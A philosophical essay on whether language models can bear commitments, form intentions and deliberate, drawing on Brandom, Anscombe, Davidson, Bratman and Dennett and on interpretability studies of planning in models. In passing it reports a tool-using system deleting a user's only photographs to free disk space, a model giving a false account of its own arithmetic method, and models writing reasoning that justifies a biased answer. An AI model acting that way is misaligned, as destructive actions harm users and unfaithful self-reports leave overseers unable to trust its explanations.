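Suppose Maria picks a mushroom and tells Tom it is a death cap. Tom counts her as committed to that claim and to whatever he thinks follows from it, such as that the mushroom is poisonous. He normally presumes that she is entitled to the claim, so he can repeat it to others and refer their questions to her. If he asks how she knows, she has to give a reason, such as the white gills, or name somebody who told her. Her reason is another claim, which Tom can also challenge. If she has nothing to offer, Tom stops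 treating her as entitled to the claim but still treats her as committed to it, because she made it. If she then says the mushroom is safe to eat, her commitments are incompatible, and she is entitled to neither until she gives one up.

Maria keeps a score for Tom too, and two people's scores for the same speaker can differ because each relies on their own beliefs about what follows from what. Hegel's distinction between deed and action fits this. Oedipus, for example, acknowledged that he had struck down a stranger, but anyone who knew who the stranger was could add that he had struck down his father.

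In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, Brandom argues that people can give reasons for what they do only if they can already give reasons for what they say, because giving a reason always involves claiming something. A man who explains that he is taking an umbrella because it is raining has claimed that it is raining, and he can be corrected if it isn't. Deciding to take the umbrella also commits him to doing something, and the content of that commitment determines what would count as carrying it out.

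In this theory, Kant's author becomes somebody who takes on commitments and whom others treat as bound by them. The drawback is that being an author now depends partly on other people, who might withhold the status from someone who deserves it or grant it to something that does not.

### Which part of a language model could hold a commitment?

A language model differs greatly from Brandom's parrot, even though critics call such models "stochastic parrots". Given the sentence about the death cap, it can output that the mushroom is poisonous and that nobody should fry it. If a user objects, it can output a reason, a retraction or a request for the user's own reasons. Judged by how well it draws inferences, it often does better than the people who use it.

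Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws on Brandom to argue that only the human side of a conversation can be accountable for what comes out of it. Someone who undertakes a commitment occupies a position in a practice where others can challenge her, penalise her and withdraw her entitlements, and where she has to bear the consequences. Fenoglio holds that people occupy such positions and language models do not. This criterion is "not behavioral but positional", so no improvement in a model's answers could satisfy it. Similarly, knowing the law perfectly does not make someone a judge if nobody has appointed her.

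Fenoglio applies this even to experiments in which models described tendencies that training had given them. Such a description may be accurate because the model's internal states caused it, without being a claim that anyone has to answer for. This seems right about existing systems. But if position is what matters, institutions might be able to create one for machines, as the law did for companies. Fenoglio leaves open whether future arrangements could do this.

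Any such arrangement would have to specify what occupies the position, which is rarely in question with people. Korsgaard argued in a 1989 reply to Derek Parfit that a person is one agent at a given time largely because she has one body to act with. However much her desires conflict, she cannot turn left and right at once, so she has to choose. Two copies of a language model in separate conversations can do different things at the same time, so they don't have to settle on one.

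A travel company's language model might tell a customer on Monday that her ticket is refundable, and cite the airline's terms when she asks why. If the airline refuses the refund on Thursday and she opens a new conversation to complain, she could reasonably ask who told her the ticket was refundable.

The model's parameters are the same on both days, but they are also used in thousands of other conversations, and in some of these the output may have been that such tickets are not refundable. If the parameters held commitments, they would hold incompatible ones on many subjects, with no record of having undertaken any of them. They are more like a tendency to make certain claims, which is different from having made them.

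A single running copy is a better candidate while it lasts. The text of Monday's conversation included the claim, so the customer could have challenged it there and received a defence or a correction. By Thursday that copy no longer existed. The phrase "running copy" is also loose, because a different computer may have processed each of her messages, with only the growing text connecting them.

The customer would probably say that the assistant told her, meaning the character that the model presents. That character has the same name and manner every time and may outlast several changes of model. The same parameters would present a different character, with different views on refunds, if they were given a different instruction. One could object that a character's promises are made only within a fiction, as Hamlet's are, but the customer is outside the fiction and loses real money.

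That leaves the whole program, including the harness, the stored records and the connection to the booking system. It could retrieve Monday's conversation and perhaps issue the refund. It fits Brandom's account best, because its commitments could last from one conversation to the next and other people could keep track of them. But the company decides which model the program uses, what it stores and how much it may pay out, and a customer who persists will soon be arguing with the company. By Korsgaard's standard, the company's principles hold the program together, so it is more like a department of the company than a person.

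Better memory would not settle whether a program is bound by its earlier commitments. People remain bound by promises they have forgotten. If a woman finds her signature on an old letter making a promise, she is bound by it even if she doesn't remember it, because she is the one who signed. A program that retrieves Monday's conversation on Thursday has a similar record, but we still need a reason to regard whatever reads that record as the one who made the commitment.

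### Measuring the stability of a model's values

The case for treating the parameters or the character as a single agent would be stronger if the same values appeared in every conversation. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have coherent values or only repeat opinions. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500, and checked whether a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, could account for the choices.

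Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for instance, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

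The more capable the model, the better such a function fitted its choices. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they become more capable, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control its values.

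In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found much less stability when they tested whether surveys can reveal the cultural values of leading language models. The results varied a good deal with the format of the questions, and a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict its agreement on others.

The two findings are compatible. A model can rank outcomes consistently when every question has the same form and still give different answers when the form changes. Forced choices also make a ranking look firmer than it is, because they leave no option for indifference. So the evidence supports only the claim that training leaves a model with dispositions that recur across separate conversations under similar conditions. That is some reason to attribute the model's preferences, if it has any, to its parameters.

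Consistency is a weak reason to attribute commitments to language models. Brandom's parrot, trained to say "red" when it sees something red, is consistent, and so is a thermostat set to 19 degrees, but neither has commitments. People often have cyclical preferences and contradict themselves from one week to the next, yet we still hold them to what they said. When someone points out a contradiction, the speaker has to withdraw one of the claims or explain why they don't conflict. An experiment could test for something similar in a language model by showing it its own inconsistent choices, asking it to defend or abandon one of them, and checking in fresh conversations whether the revision lasted. The revision could not last if the model's parameters were fixed and no record of it was stored.

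## Intention and whether a trained system can have one

Every account of moral agency described so far involves intention. Kant's borrower adopts a maxim with an end in view, Hegel holds people responsible for what they knew and willed, and for Brandom a decision is a commitment to do something. To apply these accounts to a machine, we need a more exact idea of what an intention is.

A person intends to do something when she has settled on doing it or is already doing it on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. A woman may intend to visit her sister next week, buy a train ticket with the intention of visiting her, and buy the ticket intentionally rather than by pressing the wrong button. Philosophers disagree about which of these forms explains the others.

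A goal, in the widest sense, is a state that a system's behaviour tends towards. A thermostat set to 19 degrees has a goal, and so do animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider to illustrate goal-directed activity that falls short of intentional action. A function is what something is for. A broken thermostat is still for controlling the heating, although its behaviour no longer tends towards any temperature. Intentionality, despite its name, is the property of being about something. A belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, but a person can hold it without intending anything. Searle's distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality concerns this property, not intention.

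Predictions are harder to separate from intentions, because "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk" have the same grammar. Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list a detective makes while following him around the shop. Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that if the list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. The credit-scoring model's estimates are like the detective's list. If the model gives an applicant a high probability of default and she repays, the mistake is in the estimate.

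During next-token training, a language model's outputs are like the detective's list, because training adjusts them to match a text that already exists. When the model is in use, the next word has not been written yet. The model's output becomes part of the text, and the software running the model may execute it as a command. So the fact that engineers trained a model to predict does not show that its outputs are only predictions.

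### Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe describes a man who is moving his arm up and down to work a pump, working the pump to fill the tank of a house, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Each answer to the question "Why?" gives a wider description of the same act, and the act is intentional under all of them. The man may also be casting a shadow on the rocks behind him, but if he hasn't noticed this, he will reject the question of why he is doing it, and the act is not intentional under that description. An answer such as "for no particular reason" does not reject the question, so idle doodling can still be intentional.

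According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson took up the idea that an action is something an agent does that is "intentional under some description". Hegel's treatment of Oedipus fits this idea, since Oedipus intentionally struck a stranger but did not intentionally strike his father.

Anscombe adds that the man knows what he is doing without observing it, so he does not need to watch his arm to work out that he is pumping. In her view, this knowledge is part of what makes the movement intentional pumping, not a separate event that sets the arm in motion.

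In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson held that someone acts for a reason when a desire (or some other attitude in favour of an act) and a belief together cause her to act. Suppose a woman opens a window, wanting both fresh air and to hear her neighbours quarrelling. Either desire would make sense of what she did, but she may have acted on only one of them. For Davidson, her reason is the one that caused her to open the window.

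The cause also has to produce the act in the right way. A man might plan to signal to an accomplice by shaking, and the plan might make him so nervous that he shakes. His intention caused the movement he intended, but he didn't shake intentionally. Philosophers have not agreed on how to describe the right way. Davidson also later accepted that his original theory left out intentions for the future. Someone can intend to review a book before opening it, when there is no act yet for a belief and a desire to cause.

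Michael Bratman started from intentions of that type in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not commit her to anything. An intention settles a question. If two trains would suit the woman visiting her sister equally well, she can just pick the 9:15. She must then work out how to reach the station in time, and she cannot agree to see the dentist at ten. She also shouldn't keep reconsidering which train to take unless something changes. She can leave the rest of the plan vague and fill it in later. Bratman thinks people need such plans to coordinate with one another and with their own future selves.

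### Definitions from computer science

Computer scientists have tried to define intention in a way that does not depend on asking anyone for reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed that an agent who does something intends an outcome if, roughly, she would not have done it had it made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this idea. On their definition, an agent who does a intends outcome o if some alternative a′ would have been at least as good for her had o been guaranteed anyway:

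EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with o guaranteed)

EU is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. The definition also requires that o contain nothing superfluous, meaning that guaranteeing only part of it would not have been enough.

Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. To add numbers to their example, suppose the money is worth 10 to Bob, the garage is worth 3, and the loss of the car counts as −1 because he is sorry about it.

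| What Bob does | What happens regardless | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Lights the fire | Nothing | 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 |
| Does not light it | Nothing | 0 |
| Does not light it | The insurer pays him | 10 |
| Does not light it | Alice loses her car | −1 |
| Does not light it | The garage burns down, but not the car | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Bob prefers lighting the fire (6) to doing nothing (0). If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, he would still light the fire, because 6 is more than −1, so the loss of her car is a side effect. The last row shows that Bob also intended to destroy the garage, because that was how he would get paid, even though he would rather have kept it.

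Bob is still to blame for the car. Similarly, a man whose job is to pump water to a household is to blame if he carries on after learning that the water is poisoned, whether or not the poisoning counts as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on intention holds that he poisons the household intentionally without intending to, while Anscombe thought that he need not be poisoning them intentionally if he only wants his wages.

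The simplest version of the test fails when someone has two sufficient reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove his motive. That set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

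Ward and colleagues found a different fault in the 2018 definition. A recommendation program might score points when a user keeps watching, and the user might sometimes fall asleep with the program running. Her falling asleep is the best result for the program, but the program cannot influence whether it happens. The 2018 definition implies that the program intends her to watch only when she falls asleep. Under their definition, an agent can intend only what it can affect according to its own model of the world.

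A more serious difficulty is that the result can depend on who draws up the model. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man will stop it before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and the man dying, the bystander intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, she intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence and suggest that the single variable is suitable when the bystander cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But then we have to know how she thinks before we can apply the definition.

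A trained system's model of the world is difficult to determine, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their test. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin. A program trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. By this test, it never intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

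Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it gave hints about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" straight away but continued when the user said "apple". In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The researchers suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name changed which goal it pursued.

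The C-4 trial shows a general problem with using the test on language models. A fire inspector can imagine Bob's insurer paying with everything else unchanged. But a language model receives only text, so an experimenter can guarantee an outcome only by adding words, which may change the output for some other reason.

### How the three test cases fare

The thermostat has no intentions on any of the philosophers' accounts. If someone asks why it switched the heating on, the answer is a cause: the temperature fell below 19 degrees. The thermostat has no beliefs or desires in Davidson's sense, and it makes no plans.

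Ward and colleagues' behavioural test gives a less clear result. It looks for a change in a system's policy, the rule that links its inputs to its actions, and a thermostat always follows the same rule. But GPT-4's parameters did not change between prompts either, and the researchers treated its policy as having changed because the meaning of its answers changed. By that standard, the thermostat passes. It leaves the heating off if a wood stove is going to keep the room at 19 degrees anyway, so it would count as having intended the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues admit that a very broad range of systems may count as having intentions under their test, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

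The credit-scoring model has no intentions on any of these accounts. Its estimate of an applicant's risk is somewhat like a belief, but nothing in the model is like a desire to avoid bad loans. If the government promised to cover all the lender's losses, the managers might well start approving everyone, which would show that they had been refusing people to avoid losing money. But the model would still output the same probabilities.

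The accounts differ on tool-using language models. One such system deleted someone's only copy of her photographs when she told it to free up disk space. It would presumably have deleted nothing if the disk had had plenty of free space, so by the behavioural test it intended to free up space. Her loss was a side effect, because the system would still have deleted the files to make room if she had been going to lose the photographs anyway.

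On Davidson's account, the answer depends on whether the internal states that caused the deletion were a belief and a desire. Behaviour alone cannot show this, since the account concerns what caused the behaviour. Bratman's account gives more support to the view that the system had an intention. Many such programs begin a task by writing a list of steps, such as finding the large files, checking which are duplicates and deleting those. The list settles how the program will proceed, and later tool calls fill in the details.

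Anscombe's account is the least favourable to the idea that a trained system can have intentions. The user can ask why the system deleted the folder and will get an answer in the right form. But the system may have produced that answer by reading the log and inferring a plausible explanation, as a stranger could. In that case, it would not have known without observation what it was doing, which Anscombe requires for intentional action.

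### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought we could ascribe intentions to machines without first settling what is inside them. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its program. It is far easier to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then working out the best move. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them. Christian List has since used this approach to argue about free will.

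Dennett did not think this makes everything a believer. Someone could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the universe and believes it is already there, but this would not help anyone predict anything new. The thermostat is closer to counting as a believer, because we can ascribe to it a few simple beliefs, such as that the room is too cold. Dennett saw no sharp line between it and systems with far richer beliefs.

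A common objection to Dennett's account is that it makes intention a matter of interpretation. Suppose one engineer predicts a language model's outputs by assuming it wants to please the user, and another predicts them equally well by assuming it wants a high score. Dennett accepts that there may then be no further fact about what the system wants. This is hard to accept where blame is concerned, because a court deciding whether a man meant to kill someone or only to frighten them needs to know what he intended, not which assumption better predicts his behavior.

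Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that interpreters do not invent the patterns they rely on. Martians who could predict the movement of every particle on Earth could foresee that a certain car would stop outside a certain house. But without the idea that the driver had promised to be home for dinner, they would miss something real about why the car would have ended up there by any number of routes. This seems a good reply to the charge that we can ascribe whatever intentions we like, but it does not help us choose between two sets of intentions that fit the same pattern.

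Ned Block raised a different problem in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next one. We could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, but Block argued that it would be no more intelligent than a jukebox. If he is right, having an intention depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Nobody could build such a machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Language models don't work that way, but the example is still a reason to look inside real systems.

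### Work with a purpose but no purposes

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that a language model can carry out "purpose-structured" tasks without ever having a purpose of its own. They call such a model a linguistic automaton. For example, a user who asks a model to book the cheapest flight to Rome supplies the standard of success. The task also has a natural order of steps, and the model's training data contains the work of many people who booked flights because they wanted to go somewhere.

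Barandiaran and Almendros base their argument on a theory of agency modelled on living things. On this theory, an agent maintains itself through its own activity, generates its own norms and is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does all of this in a small way. A language model's activity does not produce or maintain the model, and its goals come from training and prompts. They think it partly meets the last condition, and a tool-using model that works through a long task without new instructions comes closer.

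Much depends on whether self-maintenance matters to intention. It explains why things can go well or badly for a bacterium, and so why it has something to aim at, but the accounts of intention given by Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman do not mention it. An employee who books flights all day also works to standards that other people set, and nobody doubts that she intends to book them. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she has her own purposes for working, such as paying her rent. This is a real difference, but it concerns where her ends come from more than whether she intends to book the flights.

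### Planning inside language models

A written plan is weak evidence that a system is following one. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which researchers biased language models towards a wrong answer, and the models often produced reasoning that justified it. The bias had already determined the answer that the reasoning appeared to produce. To find out whether a model plans, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

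In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, had released the year before. They approximated parts of the model with a more readable network of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea, and traced which features had influenced each output. In one trial, they gave the model the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

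Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. A model that improvised would have chosen the first words of the line without regard to the rhyme and looked for a rhyming word only at the end. The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

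The researchers then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the chosen word, usually after writing a new sentence that led up to it. In the "rabbit" couplet, the same type of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

These experiments are good evidence that the model sometimes plans, but weaker evidence of how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model did not always plan or because their method missed the features. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because Anthropic has not published the model's parameters.

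Maar and colleagues therefore looked for planning in 23 models that anyone can download, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,050 opening lines from ten families of rhymes. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated the difference between its average activations on lines with each rhyme, then added 1.5 times that difference to its activations at a single position near the end of the first line. In most models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the correct one.

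The researchers also tested whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines that the model had written under steering led to the new rhyme instead. Steering also worked on short answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it more likely to write "a" than "an" before it reached the noun.

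Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this type is universal in language models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a reason for caution. They tested models from three families at more than ten sizes, and in all three families they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote, and the rhyme information at the line break had almost no effect.

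This affects how we should read the earlier result. All 23 of Maar and colleagues' models responded to steering at the last word of the first line, but only a few responded strongly to steering at the line break. Steering at the last word may simply change the sound the model refers back to. A person who glances at the previous line before writing each word will also produce a line that leads up to a rhyme, without first deciding which word to end on.

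For Bratman, an intention settles a question so that the person can stop considering it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B, something at the line break partly plays this role, since it is present before the line begins and influences how the line ends. In Haiku it also influences the words in between. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active in the couplet about the carrot, which looks more like a shortlist than a decision. The experiments also did not test whether a model keeps to its plan when a slightly better option comes up, or whether it drops one plan because it conflicts with another, and a single line of verse gives little opportunity for either. Longer tasks would test Bratman's conditions better, but in those the plan is usually also in the written text, so it would be hard to tell how much the activations contributed.

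Anscombe's condition requires an agent to know what she is doing as well as have a plan. Lindsey and colleagues have some evidence on this from arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another determined that it ended in 5. Asked how it had reached 95, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a separate way.

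The model's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59 does not show that it fails Anscombe's condition. Anscombe required only that people know what they are doing and why. They cannot report what their neurons do when they add, and she did not require them to. The model correctly output that it was adding 36 and 59. But it gave the wrong account of its method with no sign of doubt, which is worrying because its explanations of its other actions may also be no more than plausible stories.

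Researchers could test this by activating the features for "green" at the line break and asking the model, before it writes the line, which word will end it. If it answered "green", its report would at least depend on its plan. Even so, it might only be detecting an internal state, as a thermometer detects a temperature, whereas Anscombe's man at the pump knows without detecting anything that he is filling the tank. If the pipe has a hole and the water runs into the garden, the mistake is in what he is doing rather than in his answer, just as the shopper's mistake is in the basket. Tool-using models do something similar when they compare their results with a written plan and correct them, but they have to read the plan first, which is a form of observation.

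## Deliberation, optimisation and random sampling

An intention settles what a person will do, and deliberation is how she settles it when the answer isn't obvious. Suppose a woman's brother asks her for a loan. His need is a reason to agree, though he never repaid the loan she gave him last year, which is a reason to refuse. It also occurs to her that he would owe her a favour, but she decides that this shouldn't count. She is deliberating, because she treats these considerations as reasons and bases her decision on them.

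Many processes other than deliberation end with one option out of several. A chess program searches through positions, a calculator works out a sum, and a sieve selects the smaller stones. A route planner does all three when it searches the road network, adds up the minutes and selects the quickest route. But it cannot conclude that speed doesn't matter today because the passenger would like to see the sea. A person who is deliberating can change her mind about what matters and how much, and without that ability she would only be calculating.

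The credit-scoring model literally weighs factors, since its parameters count a missed payment against an applicant and a high income in her favour. Suppose the missed payment was the bank's mistake and a letter in her file explains this. A loan officer who reads the letter will stop holding the payment against her, but the model will keep counting it until someone corrects the record. A language model given the whole file may well output that the lender should disregard the payment. That is closer to deliberation, but how much closer depends on what produced the output.

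### How a language model picks a word

A language model computes a score for every token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a tool-using model is freeing up disk space, and only three words could come next.

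| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| move | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| delete | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The software draws one of the words at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, "delete" comes up about once in 11 draws, and at 0.5 about once in 63. Engineers can also set the software to take the highest-scoring word every time (greedy decoding) or to discard unlikely words before the draw. If it kept only the top two words at a temperature of 1, "ask" would have a probability of 0.73 and "move" 0.27.

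A random draw is not a choice in any sense that matters for responsibility. If a man throws dice to decide whether to delete his employer's files, he is responsible for throwing them, but the throw itself involves no weighing of reasons. Greedy decoding involves no chance, since it always picks the token with the highest score, and it would be strange to think that lowering the temperature makes a model more of a moral agent. If a language model deliberates, it must do so in the computation that produces the scores.

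How much the random draw matters depends on the text before it. If the model has just written that nobody has checked for a backup, the score of "ask" might rise from 2 to 6, which would give it a probability of 0.99 and leave very little to chance. People also sometimes leave a remaining choice to chance, as when someone thinks hard about whether to travel and then tosses a coin between two equally good trains. But if the software draws "delete" first and the model then writes a justification, the justification cannot have led to the draw.

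### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues that drawing words in this way could never make a language model responsible for anything. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, in which an agent's acts express commitments that she can answer for.
2. Such agency requires the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. It also requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something in themselves and not only because people interpret them that way.
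3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on transformers lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard their actions as their own.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

He supports the opening premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver can be blamed, because only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, even if it is a bad one. To explain intrinsic intentionality, he compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas the thermometer is merely faulty if the room is at 18°C.

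The conclusion would follow without the premise about free will, but that premise explains why Keshet thinks randomness is irrelevant. He understands free will as acting for reasons and owning what one does, so on his account an unpredictable output is no freer than a predictable one.

Most of the technical detail supports the claim about transformers, but some of it is wrong. His account of training leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own sampled answers. From this account he infers that the training objective contains nothing about truth, only "statistical regularities in language use". But when the reward depends on whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right, training favours correct answers over answers that merely resemble existing text. Learning this way still does not make a language model responsible for its outputs, since a dog trained with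 biscuits also learns from its own behaviour and is not morally responsible for it.

Keshet extends his argument to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or generate several answers and select one. For example, a program might produce ten solutions to a problem and keep the most frequent. He calls this "statistical selection", because the program does not treat the solutions as competing reasons or endorse one of them. His description seems right for choosing the most frequent solution, but less clearly so for the steps within a single solution, where one consideration can change what the model writes about the next.

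He also answers four objections. To followers of Dennett, he replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. To functionalists, he replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good answer to someone who looks only at behaviour, but it doesn't really meet the functionalists' objection, because they also care about how a system's internal states affect one another.

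Compatibilists think that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it, as long as those causes worked through the agent's responsiveness to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that language models respond to reasons, because their behaviour depends on statistical correlations. The remaining objection is that language models produce sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. The example isn't very strong, because a person could sincerely say both things about different promises, and a user who shows a model both outputs will usually get some attempt to reconcile them.

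### "It only learns correlations"

The reply to the compatibilists depends on the common claim that machine learning only learns correlations. This is roughly true of the signal in next-token training, which rewards only giving a high probability to the word that came next. But how a system was formed does not determine what it now computes. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever left more descendants, and it produced people who can prove theorems.

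Suppose a text contains "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =". A model could have memorised that the next number is 49, but it will also have to complete many sums that nobody has written down before. The surest way to predict their answers is to do the arithmetic.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that Anthropic's models do something like this. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. For each word, the researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that, on average, makes a model more likely to output that word at some later point. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer this sum directly, the pattern for 21 became prominent first, followed in later layers by the pattern for 42 and then the one for 49.

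The researchers also tested whether such patterns affect the answer. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although the text named neither animal. A direct association between webs, legs and the number 8 would not have produced a 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swapping that step produced the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

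The pattern for "spider" might already contain a trace of "8", so the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself. Swapping the middle step had its effect at earlier layers. They also found these word patterns operating in a model trained only on next-token prediction. The method misses concepts that have no single-token name, which may explain some of the failed swaps. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

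The claim that a system "only learns correlations" therefore describes the credit-scoring model fairly well, since that model has no intermediate steps, but it is misleading about large language models, which have them. Having intermediate steps doesn't show that language models deliberate, because a pocket calculator can also work through a sum in several steps.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a decision. A model read a record of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and a statement that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again. Before it answered, patterns for "repeat" or "switch" became active, depending on the outcome, and swapping the two patterns reversed the choice. So something inside the model connects a consideration to an act. But the prompt had told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch, and the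 task gave it no occasion to question whether being happy with A was a good reason to choose A again.

### Trading values on a single scale

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Radha Sarma argues from optimisation rather than from sampling. Sarma holds that being bound by a norm means treating some acts as forbidden, whatever their benefits. Gradient descent needs a single number to improve, so training has to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score. A system trained this way can only trade these values against one another. For example, if accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 101, the system will give up accuracy to please the user.

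Sarma adds that such a system can never stop on the grounds that continuing would be wrong. It always produces the highest-scoring output, and a refusal is just another output that might score highest. An autopilot whose instruments contradict each other keeps optimising, whereas a human pilot can see that continuing would be impermissible.

Whether this is true depends on the numbers. Suppose the benefit of an act is always between 0 and 10, breaching a norm carries a penalty of 11, and the system can always do something harmless that is worth 0. Even the most beneficial breach is then worth only 10 − 11 = −1, so a maximiser never chooses an act that is certain to breach the norm. The example about accuracy works only because nothing limits how many points the system can get for pleasing the user.

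Risks are a different matter. An act with benefit b and a probability p of breaching the norm has an expected value of

b − 11p

With a penalty of 11, a benefit of 1 and a risk of 5%, the value is 1 − (0.05 × 11) = 0.45, so the maximiser accepts the risk. For a benefit of 10, it would accept a risk as high as 90%, because 10 − (0.9 × 11) = 0.1, which is still more than 0. For the same benefit, the penalty would have to exceed 200 to rule out a 5% risk, and 10,000 to rule out a risk of one in a thousand.

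No finite penalty rules out every risk. An infinite penalty would give almost every act a score of minus infinity, since almost any act has some tiny chance of leading to a breach, and the system could not rank those acts. Sarma also rejects infinite penalties, arguing that they are mathematically unstable and still a form of maximisation.

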